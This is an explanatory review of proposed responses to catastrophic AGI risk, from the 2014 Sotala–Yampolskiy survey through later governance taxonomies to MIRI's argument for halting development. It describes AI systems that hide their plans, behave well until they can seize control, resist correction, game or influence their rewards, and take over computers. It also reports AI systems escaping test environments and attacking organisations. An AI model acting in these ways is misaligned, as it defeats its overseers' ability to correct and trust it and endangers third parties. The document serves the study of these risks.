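An **Oracle AI** would only answer questions, leaving people to make and carry out the decisions. Its main weakness is that its owners would have strong reasons to let it act for itself. Trading programs already make decisions within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve them, and the operators of some missile defenses have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. People may also stop using their own judgment. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn worried that doctors would come to automatically follow the advice of APACHE, a medical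 program, until it was in effect making the clinical decisions.

**Top-down design** starts with an ethical theory and builds a system to carry it out. Its main weakness is that no theory so far captures everything people value. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, are too ambiguous to program and often conflict once defined precisely. A machine following classical utilitarianism could end up altering people's brains, and so could one instructed to satisfy their preferences.

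**Value learning**, a top-down approach, would have the AGI infer human values from evidence, so nobody would have to write them all down. Its main weakness is that nobody knows how to define the right inference. Human choices are inconsistent, and people also have desires about their desires, as when an addict wants a drug but wishes not to want it. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" would aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. By one interpretation, the AGI would have to model everyone on Earth and how their values would change as they interacted. The AGI would also have to behave safely before it finished learning.

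**Bottom-up design** relies on evolution, rewards or experience to produce good behavior, without an explicit theory of ethics. Its main weakness is that a system can behave well in every test and still behave badly in a new kind of situation. J. Storrs Hall looked for "evolutionary invariants," traits such as guaranteed honesty and long planning horizons that might survive competition between AGIs and also make them treat people well. But cooperation is most beneficial between parties of similar power, and AGIs might cooperate with one another while exploiting people.

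**Human-like AGI** would learn morality as people do because its mind would work in a similar way. Its main weakness is that nobody knows how close the similarity must be, and a small difference might lead to values that most people would find repugnant. Even a perfect copy of a human mind would have problems, since people often abuse power. Developers would also have commercial reasons to depart from the human model, and less human-like systems might outcompete the safer ones.

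The **AGI Nanny** would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would prevent anyone from developing dangerous technologies, including more advanced AGI, while humanity worked out how to build a better successor. After a set period it would hand over control. Its main weakness is that its goals would have to be specified precisely before it took charge, which might be no easier than specifying goals for an AGI that was free to act.

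**Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property. An AGI might have to prove that any change to its own code would preserve its goals before making the change. The main weakness is that a proof depends on assumptions that may be wrong. For example, attackers have broken implementations of communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs relied on an inaccurate model of how the protocols worked in practice.

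**Motivational weaknesses** make an AGI easier to control without making its values better. One version gives the AGI a high discount rate, so that it cares much more about the next hour than the next decade and makes few long-term plans. Another gives it goals that are easy to satisfy. If an AGI received almost the maximum reward just for cooperating, it would have little to gain from a conflict with people, even one it expected to win. The main drawback of these weaknesses is that developers in a race would be tempted to loosen or remove them.

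### What the authors recommended

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favored regulation, human enhancement, confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses. They supported regulation despite its difficulties because they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios. The last three are technical measures that could help a cautious team, but they would not stop a careless team elsewhere or guarantee the safety of a sufficiently intelligent system.

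For the long term, "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk: A Survey" calls for a way to guarantee the safety of AGIs that act freely. It considers value learning the most reliable approach if anyone can make it work, and human-like AGI less reliable but perhaps easier to build. Both would benefit from formal verification, since a system that keeps rewriting itself might otherwise lose its original goals. The survey endorses the view that funding safety research is the primary solution.

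### How the responses depend on takeoff speed

Integration requires a soft takeoff, because laws and markets adapt gradually and a small group of AGIs that took control of the world within months would have no need to fit into them. But a soft takeoff would not be enough, because it too would eventually produce AGIs too powerful for people or narrow AI to police. Policing them would require AGIs that were already safe.

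Regulation can also come too late. Goertzel and Pitt thought that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik," an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to the public, as the Soviet satellite did for spaceflight. Full AGI might follow soon afterward, but negotiating a new arms control treaty would take considerably longer.

Mutual policing could cope with a faster takeoff than human institutions could, because AGIs would monitor one another, but it fails if one system gets far ahead of the rest. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that whether a takeoff counts as hard depends on who is trying to stop it. Even a network of AGIs a hundred times as intelligent as a network of people might face a system it could not overtake. Whether mutual policing works therefore depends more on how far the leading system is ahead of the others than on how many months the takeoff lasts.

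Value learning can fail in a hard takeoff if the learning continues after the AGI is powerful. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGIs and people to work out human values together by discussing possible futures in detail, and an AGI that took control early would cut this process short. A design that was safe from the beginning could work in either a hard or a soft takeoff. The 2014 paper gave safe design priority over integration partly for this reason, and partly because integration would need safe AGIs anyway.

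The speed of takeoff would still affect how many developers had to use the safe design. In a soft takeoff with many competing AGIs, nearly all developers would have to use it. If a hard takeoff left one AGI in control of the world, the outcome might depend on whether that AGI was safe.

Some proposals would change the speed of the takeoff. Limits on hardware would slow everyone down if governments could enforce them. Goertzel and Pitt suggested programming AGIs to consult people and other AGIs extensively as they improved themselves, which would slow only the systems with this restriction. The AGI Nanny would hold back the development of more advanced systems. If they worked, these measures could turn a hard takeoff into a soft one, or into something close to Bugaj and Goertzel's capped intelligence scenario.

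### Two judgments that events have tested

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI regulation was unlikely in the near future because mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. They also doubted that rules for AI applications would extend to basic research.

The first judgment held for several years. In 2018, Everitt, Lea and Hutter still wrote in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that public policy on AGI did not exist, because governments seldom separated it from their general AI policies. The European Union adopted its AI Act in spring 2024, and the law entered into force that August, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The obligations for makers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI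 Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

The EU AI Act covers some of the dangers in the 2014 survey. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists control problems "relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models as possible risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

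In the United States, the states acted before Congress. California's law of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its threshold for a catastrophe is far below the survey's threshold of ten million deaths. A single incident counts if it involves one of several dangers, such as a model that evades its developer's control, and either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish their methods for managing these risks. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Illinois was the first to require annual independent audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

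These state laws are milder than the review boards in the survey, which could have banned a project. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The doubt about basic research has proved more accurate, though not completely. California requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally and to send the state summaries, so its law covers some work done before a model's release. The EU's Act has exemptions for research, and a planned investigation may show how far they extend. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg report, describes the European Commission's plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly from December 2026, over AI systems that broke out of test environments and attacked other organizations.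 Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemptions.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, unworkable as a route to safe AGI. Rewards match human goals only while people control how the system gets them, and a powerful AGI might take over that control. Bill Hibbard had once proposed using this method to train AGIs to value human happiness, but he withdrew the idea because an AGI could increase its reward by altering people to be as happy as possible, even against their will.

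Developers later used reinforcement learning widely. Everitt and colleagues called it the most promising framework for developing AGI, and California's law includes it in the training that counts toward the limit of 10²⁶ operations.

Reinforcement learning has also changed since the survey. Everitt and colleagues describe a version in which a person compares short video clips of a system's behavior. A program learns from these ratings to predict what the person prefers, and its predictions supply the reward. If the person always gives low ratings to clips in which the system falls off a cliff, the system learns to avoid cliffs without anyone writing a rule about them. This version is partly value learning, which Sotala and Yampolskiy considered the most reliable long-term approach, and partly reinforcement learning, which they rejected and placed on a separate branch of their tree.

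The combination has not removed their objection. A poorly chosen reward can still produce the wrong behavior. One program in a boat-racing game went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of trying to win. Learning the reward from people avoids some of these mistakes, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an AGI might influence the ratings to make its reward easier to earn. Success with weaker systems shows that reinforcement learning can shape behavior while people control the rewards, but the 2014 objection was about an AGI powerful enough to take that control away.

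## Later ways of classifying responses

Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted responses by whether they act on society, on an AI's surroundings or on its design. Later authors have sorted them by other features, such as how many AI systems a response covers or what a government hopes to achieve with it. The feature they choose affects which proposals people compare and which gaps they notice.

### Bostrom's two kinds of control

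Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers how a project that is about to build a superintelligent machine could prevent it from doing harm. Bostrom divides the options into capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

Bostrom listed four methods of capability control. The project could confine the machine, give it incentives to cooperate, restrict its intelligence or knowledge, or install tripwires, which are automatic tests that shut it down if they detect signs of danger. He also listed four methods of motivation selection. The project could write the machine's goals or rules directly, limit its ambitions, or have it work out the right values for itself, as in the survey's value learning. It could also start with a mind that already has acceptable motives, such as a person's, and make it more intelligent. Bostrom regarded capability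 control as a temporary measure, since people could not count on restraining a superintelligence forever.

An AI with deliberately restricted intelligence and an AI with good values would both fall under the survey's internal constraints, because both safeguards are features of the design. Bostrom's division puts them in separate categories, which is useful for thinking about a hard takeoff. Self-improvement would remove the restriction on an AI's intelligence, but an AI with good values would have a reason to preserve those values as it improved. Bostrom discussed laws, treaties and other developers separately from these two categories.

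Everitt and colleagues later divided technical work more finely, by the problem researchers are trying to solve. Value specification means giving an AGI the right goals, and reliability means making sure it keeps them. Corrigibility means the AGI cooperates when people try to fix a mistake in its design. For example, an AGI that is uncertain about its goals may treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it ought to be off. Bostrom would count both value specification and corrigibility as motivation selection, but corrigibility is a safeguard in case value specification fails. The other problems Everitt and colleagues list include security, safe learning and intelligibility, which means people can understand the AGI's decisions. They put AGI's legal, economic, political and military effects into a single category.

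### One safe AI or a safe world

Making one AI safe does not stop someone else from building a dangerous one. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, therefore distinguished local solutions, such as confinement or alignment, which affect one AI, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. They considered most of the proposals in the 2014 survey local. Sotala and Yampolskiy had recognized that nearly all AGIs would need to be safe, but their tree does not show which proposals could achieve this.

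Turchin and colleagues sorted global solutions mainly by the number of advanced AIs that would exist. Solutions with no advanced AI required governments to ban the technology or restrict something it needs. The scarcest input they found was chip factories, with about 200 worldwide, but closing them would leave existing computers in use. They rejected these solutions because people would lose the benefits of AI and because the pressure to build it was too strong.

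A single advanced AI would have to prevent the creation of others to remain the only one. Any method that made it safe would then protect the whole world. But an AI built in the United States would have to stop projects in China, which could be an act of war, and a rival that learned of the plan might attack first. If there were many AIs, they could police one another, as in the survey's AGI enforcement.

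The number of AIs depends partly on takeoff speed. A slower takeoff gives more teams time to reach superintelligence, so it favors solutions that involve many AIs. A very fast takeoff could leave a single AI in control before any network of equals forms.

Turchin and colleagues' last group, in which people become part of an AI system, does not fit a classification by number of AIs. It includes brain implants, uploaded minds and countries that gradually turn into "AI-states" during a soft takeoff lasting years. One uploaded person who prevented the creation of any other superintelligence would fit equally well under "one AI," and a network of uploads under "many AIs." National laws are also hard to place. California's rules cover several developers, so they are more than local, but they do not apply to the rest of the world. Turchin and colleagues suggested that similar laws in most developed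 countries might substitute for a global rule.

The most practical part of their paper is about how a local solution could become global. Governments could require it by treaty, or a company could sell it. A reliable alignment method would appeal to any developer who wanted an AI to follow instructions, so it could spread as a commercial service, as antivirus software has. However, a buyer might give the AI selfish or dangerous goals.

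### Four courses for governments

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) sort responses by the course that governments take, and describe four scenarios. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Peter Barnett is a different person from the Barnett who compared definitions of takeoff.

In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and eventually use them to impose a moratorium that might last decades. They could build the off switch before agreeing that a halt was necessary. In the US National Project, the American government races to develop advanced AI and uses its lead to control AI development elsewhere. Light-Touch resembles the world of 2025, with private companies in charge and little government intervention. In Threat of Sabotage, rival powers keep progress slow by threatening to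 disrupt any project that looks dangerous. The threat works only while they can detect and disrupt a project before it gains a decisive advantage, so a hard takeoff could undermine it.

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four dangers. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
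| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' own judgments, and they favor a halt. They are still useful because they show that reducing one danger can increase another. For example, a national project could keep powerful AI away from terrorists, but rival governments might go to war to stop it.

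Sotala and Yampolskiy's tree has branches for governments that regulate or ban AI, but none for governments that race to build it or sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher's scheme separates these courses clearly, but it sorts individual measures poorly because the same measure can appear in several scenarios. For example, protecting models so well that no foreign government could steal or damage them would help a national project keep its lead, and would help a halt by preventing dangerous models from spreading. It would also weaken a system of sabotage threats, which requires that rivals can see and disrupt each other's work. Technical safety research could likewise contribute to any of the four courses.

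Governments can also change course. Barnett and Scher expect Light-Touch to end because AI will become too important militarily and economically for governments to leave alone. An earlier comparison, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, considers how easily countries could move between cooperative development, a pursuit of strategic advantage and a global moratorium. Moving from cooperative development to a moratorium would be fairly easy, because governments could tighten their controls step by step. Moving from a race for strategic advantage to either of the others would be much harder, because racing damages the cooperation they require. The first choice therefore matters more in a fast takeoff, because governments may not have time to change it.

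### The MIT taxonomy of measures

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) started with published lists of measures and looked for categories to fit them. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, chose 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and a California bill. They extracted 831 measures, counting anything that would reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk from AI.

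The researchers began with the measures in four documents and tried several ways of sorting them, such as by who acts or by which risk the measure addresses. The best fit sorted measures by the stage of an AI system's life at which they apply and by whether they act on the technology or on people. The researchers revised the categories three times, testing each revision on a new document. They also tried using language models to extract the measures, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed them, so people did the final extraction and sorting.

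The result has four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Measures | Share | Some subcategories or examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing; staged deployment; incident response |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management; whistleblower protection; safety decision frameworks |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure; incident reporting; third-party access |
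| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model alignment; model security; content controls |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | "Safety culture"; avoiding hype |

Only nine of the 831 measures are for model alignment, compared with 11 for managing environmental impact. In the 2014 survey, safe design was one of the three main branches. The difference is partly because most of the documents advise organizations on how to run AI projects. The counts also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. Two documents, from the US standards agency and the British government, supplied 373 measures, or 45% of the total. Saeri and colleagues warn that a measure's frequency does not show how important it is or how many organizations have adopted it.

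The taxonomy is most detailed where the 2014 tree is vague. Board oversight, whistleblower protection and limits on conflicts of interest each have a subcategory, whereas the 2014 tree would have put them all under "regulate research." The taxonomy is weaker on measures that a company cannot carry out alone, and it does not record whether a measure would still work if AI progress sped up. Eighty of the measures involve monitoring deployed systems or responding to incidents, which help only if people have time to notice a problem and act.

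### Three purposes during an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) sorts policies by their purpose. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper addresses one danger, an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Ordinary policymaking would be too slow for this, so the paper recommends that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears.

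Governments would first need to know how far AI companies have automated their own research. Companies often use new systems internally before releasing them, so outsiders could miss the start of an acceleration. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report standard indicators, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how companies split spending among staff, experiments and AI labor. Governments could also require independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally, or place auditors inside companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants.

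Governments could steer and constrain an explosion by limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They could arrange with data centers to pause particular research workloads, and develop ways to verify that companies or countries are keeping agreements to slow down. This group of responses also includes funding alignment research and taking steps to prevent war, such as sharing information about incidents. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favored one.

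Adapting means preparing society for AI's effects. Governments could write emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, set legal limits on their own use of AI, and fund medical countermeasures against new biological weapons. Chan and colleagues explain that some of this work cannot wait because AI may not always speed up defense as much as attack. It might speed up both equally in computer security, where both are digital. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

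The purposes overlap in places. For example, the scheme puts procedures for a data center incident under steering and emergency plans for a loss of control under adapting, although a government might use both on the same day. The scheme is also of little use to an engineer choosing between designs, because nearly all technical safety work falls under a single recommendation to support it.

### Five measures in three schemes

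To show how the schemes differ, the table applies the categories of the 2014 survey, the MIT taxonomy and Chan and colleagues to the same five measures. Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what happens inside an AI model.

| Measure | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Saeri and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period between models | Societal: regulate research | Governance: safety decision frameworks | Steer and constrain |
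| Outside auditors | Societal: regulate research | Operational process: testing and auditing | Gain visibility |
| Ban on superintelligence | Societal: relinquish the technology | No clear place; nearest is safety decision frameworks | Steer and constrain |
| Interpretability tools | No clear place; nearest is formal verification | Depends on use: model alignment, or testing and auditing | Steer and constrain, as safety research |
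| Medical countermeasures | Societal: regulate research, as differential technological progress | No clear place; nearest is incident response | Adapt |

The 2014 tree puts waiting periods, auditors and medical countermeasures under "regulate research." Chan and colleagues' scheme separates them by purpose, since waiting periods delay progress, auditors find out what companies are doing, and medical countermeasures protect people from disease. The 2014 tree better distinguishes a waiting period, after which developers continue, from a ban, under which they give up the technology, perhaps permanently, but Chan and colleagues class both as constraints.

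The MIT taxonomy is the most useful of the three for someone drafting an audit law. It separates the audit from the access auditors need and from the disclosure of risks to outsiders. A law that covered only the audit could leave auditors without access to the model, or the public without the results.

Interpretability tools are hard to classify because they produce knowledge but do not restrain anything themselves. Developers can use this knowledge to improve a model's goals, and auditors can use it to decide whether a model is safe. Everitt and colleagues' list has a natural category for these tools, intelligibility, because the list is based on the problems researchers face.

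Barnett and Scher also differ from Chan and colleagues on the strategic role of medical countermeasures. Barnett and Scher discuss investing in defensive technologies to make the Light-Touch scenario safer, but are pessimistic because biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against. Chan and colleagues recognize the same imbalance but treat it as a reason to start work on countermeasures early. The two positions are compatible if countermeasures reduce the damage from an attack without making a light-touch policy safe enough.

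None of the three schemes in the table separates a ban in one country from a ban everywhere. Turchin and colleagues' distinction matters here because a national ban would stop the developers who obeyed it while their foreign competitors continued. Waiting periods have the same problem. If one country makes its companies wait three months between models and another does not, the companies that wait could lose three months of their lead each time.

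## The view that takeoff will be hard and development must stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a hard takeoff is likely. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), conclude that governments must prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

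### The argument of 2008

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post from his debate with Robin Hanson, builds on his contrast between evolution, which never changed its own method, and a mind that can rewrite itself. He argued that human technology resembles evolution in this respect, because it improved at a roughly exponential rate while the brains behind it hardly changed. He compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner of $1,000 of bonds at 10% spends the interest, the bonds pay $100 every year. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the payments rise to $110, then $121, and so on.

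Yudkowsky thought this process would either soon stall, as improvements stopped leading to further improvements, or quickly take the AI far past people, which he called going "FOOM." He argued that a takeoff slow enough for people to manage would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and that there was no particular reason to expect an AI to fall within that narrow range of speeds. One commenter replied that people would do all the early work of improving the AI, perhaps for many years, so progress would be limited to human speed at first. That was a good prediction of the years since, but it leaves open what happens once AI does most of that work.

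The post also gives three reasons to expect sudden jumps. The first is the difference between chimpanzees and people. They share about 95% of their DNA and their brains have much the same parts, but only people build spacecraft. A few final changes to a mind's design might therefore make it far more capable.

An AI might also gain computing power suddenly, whereas the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It then rents computers, or takes over poorly defended ones on the internet, and has 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement also runs on the larger system.

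The last reason is insight. Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff to begin when an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. The AI could then redesign every part of the process that had produced it.

The first project to reach this point might pull far ahead of the rest, though Hanson disputed this. MIRI illustrates the advantage by comparing superintelligence to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, which would give them about 190 years of thinking time each week. MIRI accepts that experiments would not speed up as much, but expects such minds to save time by using simulations and very small machines.

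Yudkowsky did not try to calculate how long a takeoff would last. He thought there would be too many bottlenecks and lucky discoveries for any model to predict its course, so his argument supports a hard takeoff but gives no reason to expect hours rather than months.

### What the chimpanzee comparison shows

Yudkowsky called the comparison between humans and chimpanzees only a light suggestion. Their lineages separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to accumulate, so the gap between them could be the sum of many steps.

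Paul Christiano, who expected a slow takeoff, had a different objection, which he and Yudkowsky discussed online in September 2021. He argued that chimpanzees were never selected for technical ability. Humans gained it as a side effect of selection for other things, and side effects can appear abruptly. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so if general intelligence is useful, they should find weak versions of it early and improve them gradually. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution is still evidence about which minds are possible. A small addition to a brain that had evolved for a chimpanzee's problems produced one that could also handle nuclear physics, so an AI project might find a similar addition.

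The human case shows that a jump is possible, but a single case is weak evidence of how likely developers are to encounter one. Culture also complicates the comparison. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people without their stock of inherited knowledge would not be much more intelligent than other apes. If he is right, much of the human advantage came from accumulated learning, and AI systems already get a large share of that learning from their training data. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, where they write that language and science may not be thresholds for AI because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

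### Gradual training and sudden effects

In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that edited its own source code. Today's developers instead train neural networks, whose abilities depend on billions or trillions of learned numbers that nobody can edit by hand to produce a chosen goal. One commenter on the post expected that an AI's mind would similarly consist mostly of learned connections, which would leave little code to improve. Another answered that an AI could build a better AI, whether or not the result counted as the same system.

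That answer preserves the feedback loop but probably slows it down. If each successor needs a large training run, the next cycle can't begin until enough chips are available and the run is finished. A takeoff within months remains possible, but one within minutes is harder to imagine than it was when editing code seemed sufficient, unless AI finds a way to train its successors with much less compute.

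Yudkowsky and Soares reply that smooth progress can still cross a threshold. Their example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, if every 1,000 produce 999, fewer than one is left after 10,000 generations. If every 1,000 produce 1,001, there are about 22 million. The physics is the same in both cases, and the amount of uranium may differ only slightly. The analogy does not show whether AI research has a similar threshold.

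They also point out that AI systems grow quickly. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, whereas OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, based on an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes less than ten months. But this growth also counts against the simplest version of the argument, because it happened without a runaway takeoff. Any threshold must therefore depend on more than size.

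Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about what would happen just before takeoff. Christiano expected AI to double the speed of AI research, perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. He expected an AI that could take off in a month to appear years before one that could do so in a day. He thought large jumps mostly occurred in neglected fields. For example, AI became much better at the board game Go when a large company took over from individual programmers, but he thought nobody could make a similar jump in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

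Yudkowsky answered that inventors often succeed outside the areas that attract the most investment, as the Wright brothers did. He thought the decisive AI system might likewise be an odd prototype that few people had funded. He also expected regulation to keep earlier AI from transforming the economy.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction that would test their views before it was too late. Their clearest was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

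Yudkowsky had given the result about twice the probability that Christiano had, so by the usual rule for weighing forecasts, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano accepted this arithmetic but said it would be reasonable to change one's mind less, since neither of them had studied the question carefully. The result is also weak evidence about takeoff, because rapid but steady progress could produce a gold medal as easily as a sudden jump could.

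Christiano had also predicted that coding assistants would improve step by step and greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. Much of this has since happened, but Yudkowsky had said that neither stagnation nor a leap in these tools would surprise him much. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted extraordinary events at the end but made almost no predictions about what would come before. This is a weakness, because years of gradual progress can neither confirm nor refute Yudkowsky's view.

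### Why alignment would have to work the first time

Engineers usually make a new technology reliable by studying its failures. MIRI argues that they can't do this with superintelligence because the first serious failure could kill everyone. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the problem as a gap between before and after. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to destroy humanity or to resist changes to its goals, so researchers can safely test their ideas. After it, an AI that tried to do either would succeed, so the ideas must already work. Yudkowsky calls this getting alignment right on the "first critical try."

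Tests on weak systems can mislead because a weak system has no opportunity to take over. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game. A capable AI with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well until it could seize control, so it would pass the same tests as an AI with the right goals. It would also have reason to resist correction, since being given new goals would interfere with achieving its existing ones.

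*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates the danger with Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. Controllers lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidizer had leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The builders could not repair a fault that appeared only under real flight conditions.

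In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could try again after each failure. He worries that first attempts usually rely on fragile methods. For decades, for example, most neural networks used the sigmoid, a complicated function that transmits training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers later found that a much simpler function works far better. He thinks alignment probably has simple, robust solutions too, but nobody yet knows what they are.

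Christiano agrees that some attempt will be the first critical one, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with being unable to learn from earlier experiments. A comment on *Irretrievability* quotes Christiano's view that trial and error will teach researchers a great deal about alignment. Space engineers, for example, test valves before launch. The two disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems will still hold for powerful ones. A faster takeoff would mean a larger difference between the last system researchers can safely study and the first that could defeat them.

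A soft start could make this worse by reassuring people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI progress to a colony of bacteria that doubles every hour, which is invisible for a day or two and then covers the dish within hours. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they add that a company might automate all of its AI research without outsiders noticing anything alarming.

The AI might also hide the danger. In 2021 Yudkowsky described an early system that partly understands which behavior its operators dislike and avoids it, so the operators think they have succeeded in making it behave well. A later system that could hide only most of its plans would wait until it could hide them all, so people would get no warning from a failed takeover. MIRI adds that the first AI systems to deceive people do it badly, which leads some observers to dismiss the problem.

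AI systems have broken out of test environments and attacked other organizations, visibly enough for European regulators to plan an investigation. These warnings make it less likely that a takeoff would come without any. But people might still not respond in time, and a more capable system might not make the same mistakes.

### From building a safe AI to stopping development

MIRI did not always want to stop AI development. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an early introduction to its work, lists the institute's activities as research, education and conferences, and says that it did not see its job as predicting whether AI would turn out well or badly. Its technical program, described in Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, covered reliable designs, error-tolerant designs, and ways to specify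 values.

The prospect of a hard takeoff made this plan attractive, because one careful team with a safe design might then protect the whole world. In 2021 Yudkowsky still said that such a team should hold its system back until it could prevent other projects from ending the world. But he feared that rivals could build a dangerous system before then.

The plan fails if nobody knows how to make the first system safe. By September 2024, MIRI (2024) was warning of an imminent risk of extinction and would not rule out superintelligence within a year or two. In *The Problem*, MIRI says alignment might take several generations of researchers. It doubts that a well-funded crash program would work, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one. OpenAI had started a team to align superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later. MIRI now says it makes no difference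 whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first, because none of them could control it.

Yudkowsky and Soares took this case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on September 16, 2025. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training without choosing the goals that result. In their analogy, as described in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, evolution gave people a taste for sugar, and people used their growing power to invent sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value. An AI trained to win human approval might similarly come to prefer something that has little to do with human welfare, and pursue it once it had the power.

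Yudkowsky and Soares think a hard takeoff is fairly likely, but the claim in their book's title does not depend on one. They say that AI would eventually surpass people and kill them even if it improved slowly. Speed determines how soon governments must act. This argument differs significantly from the 2008 one, because someone who expects a soft takeoff now also has to answer the book's claims about alignment.

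A review in Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven because the book leaves open how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Takeoff speed matters most for the last question. A long period with nearly superhuman systems would give researchers time to study alignment and governments time to react, though it would not guarantee success.

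### The draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty to halt development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would eventually include as many countries as possible. The researchers estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

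The draft limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model and the number of chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
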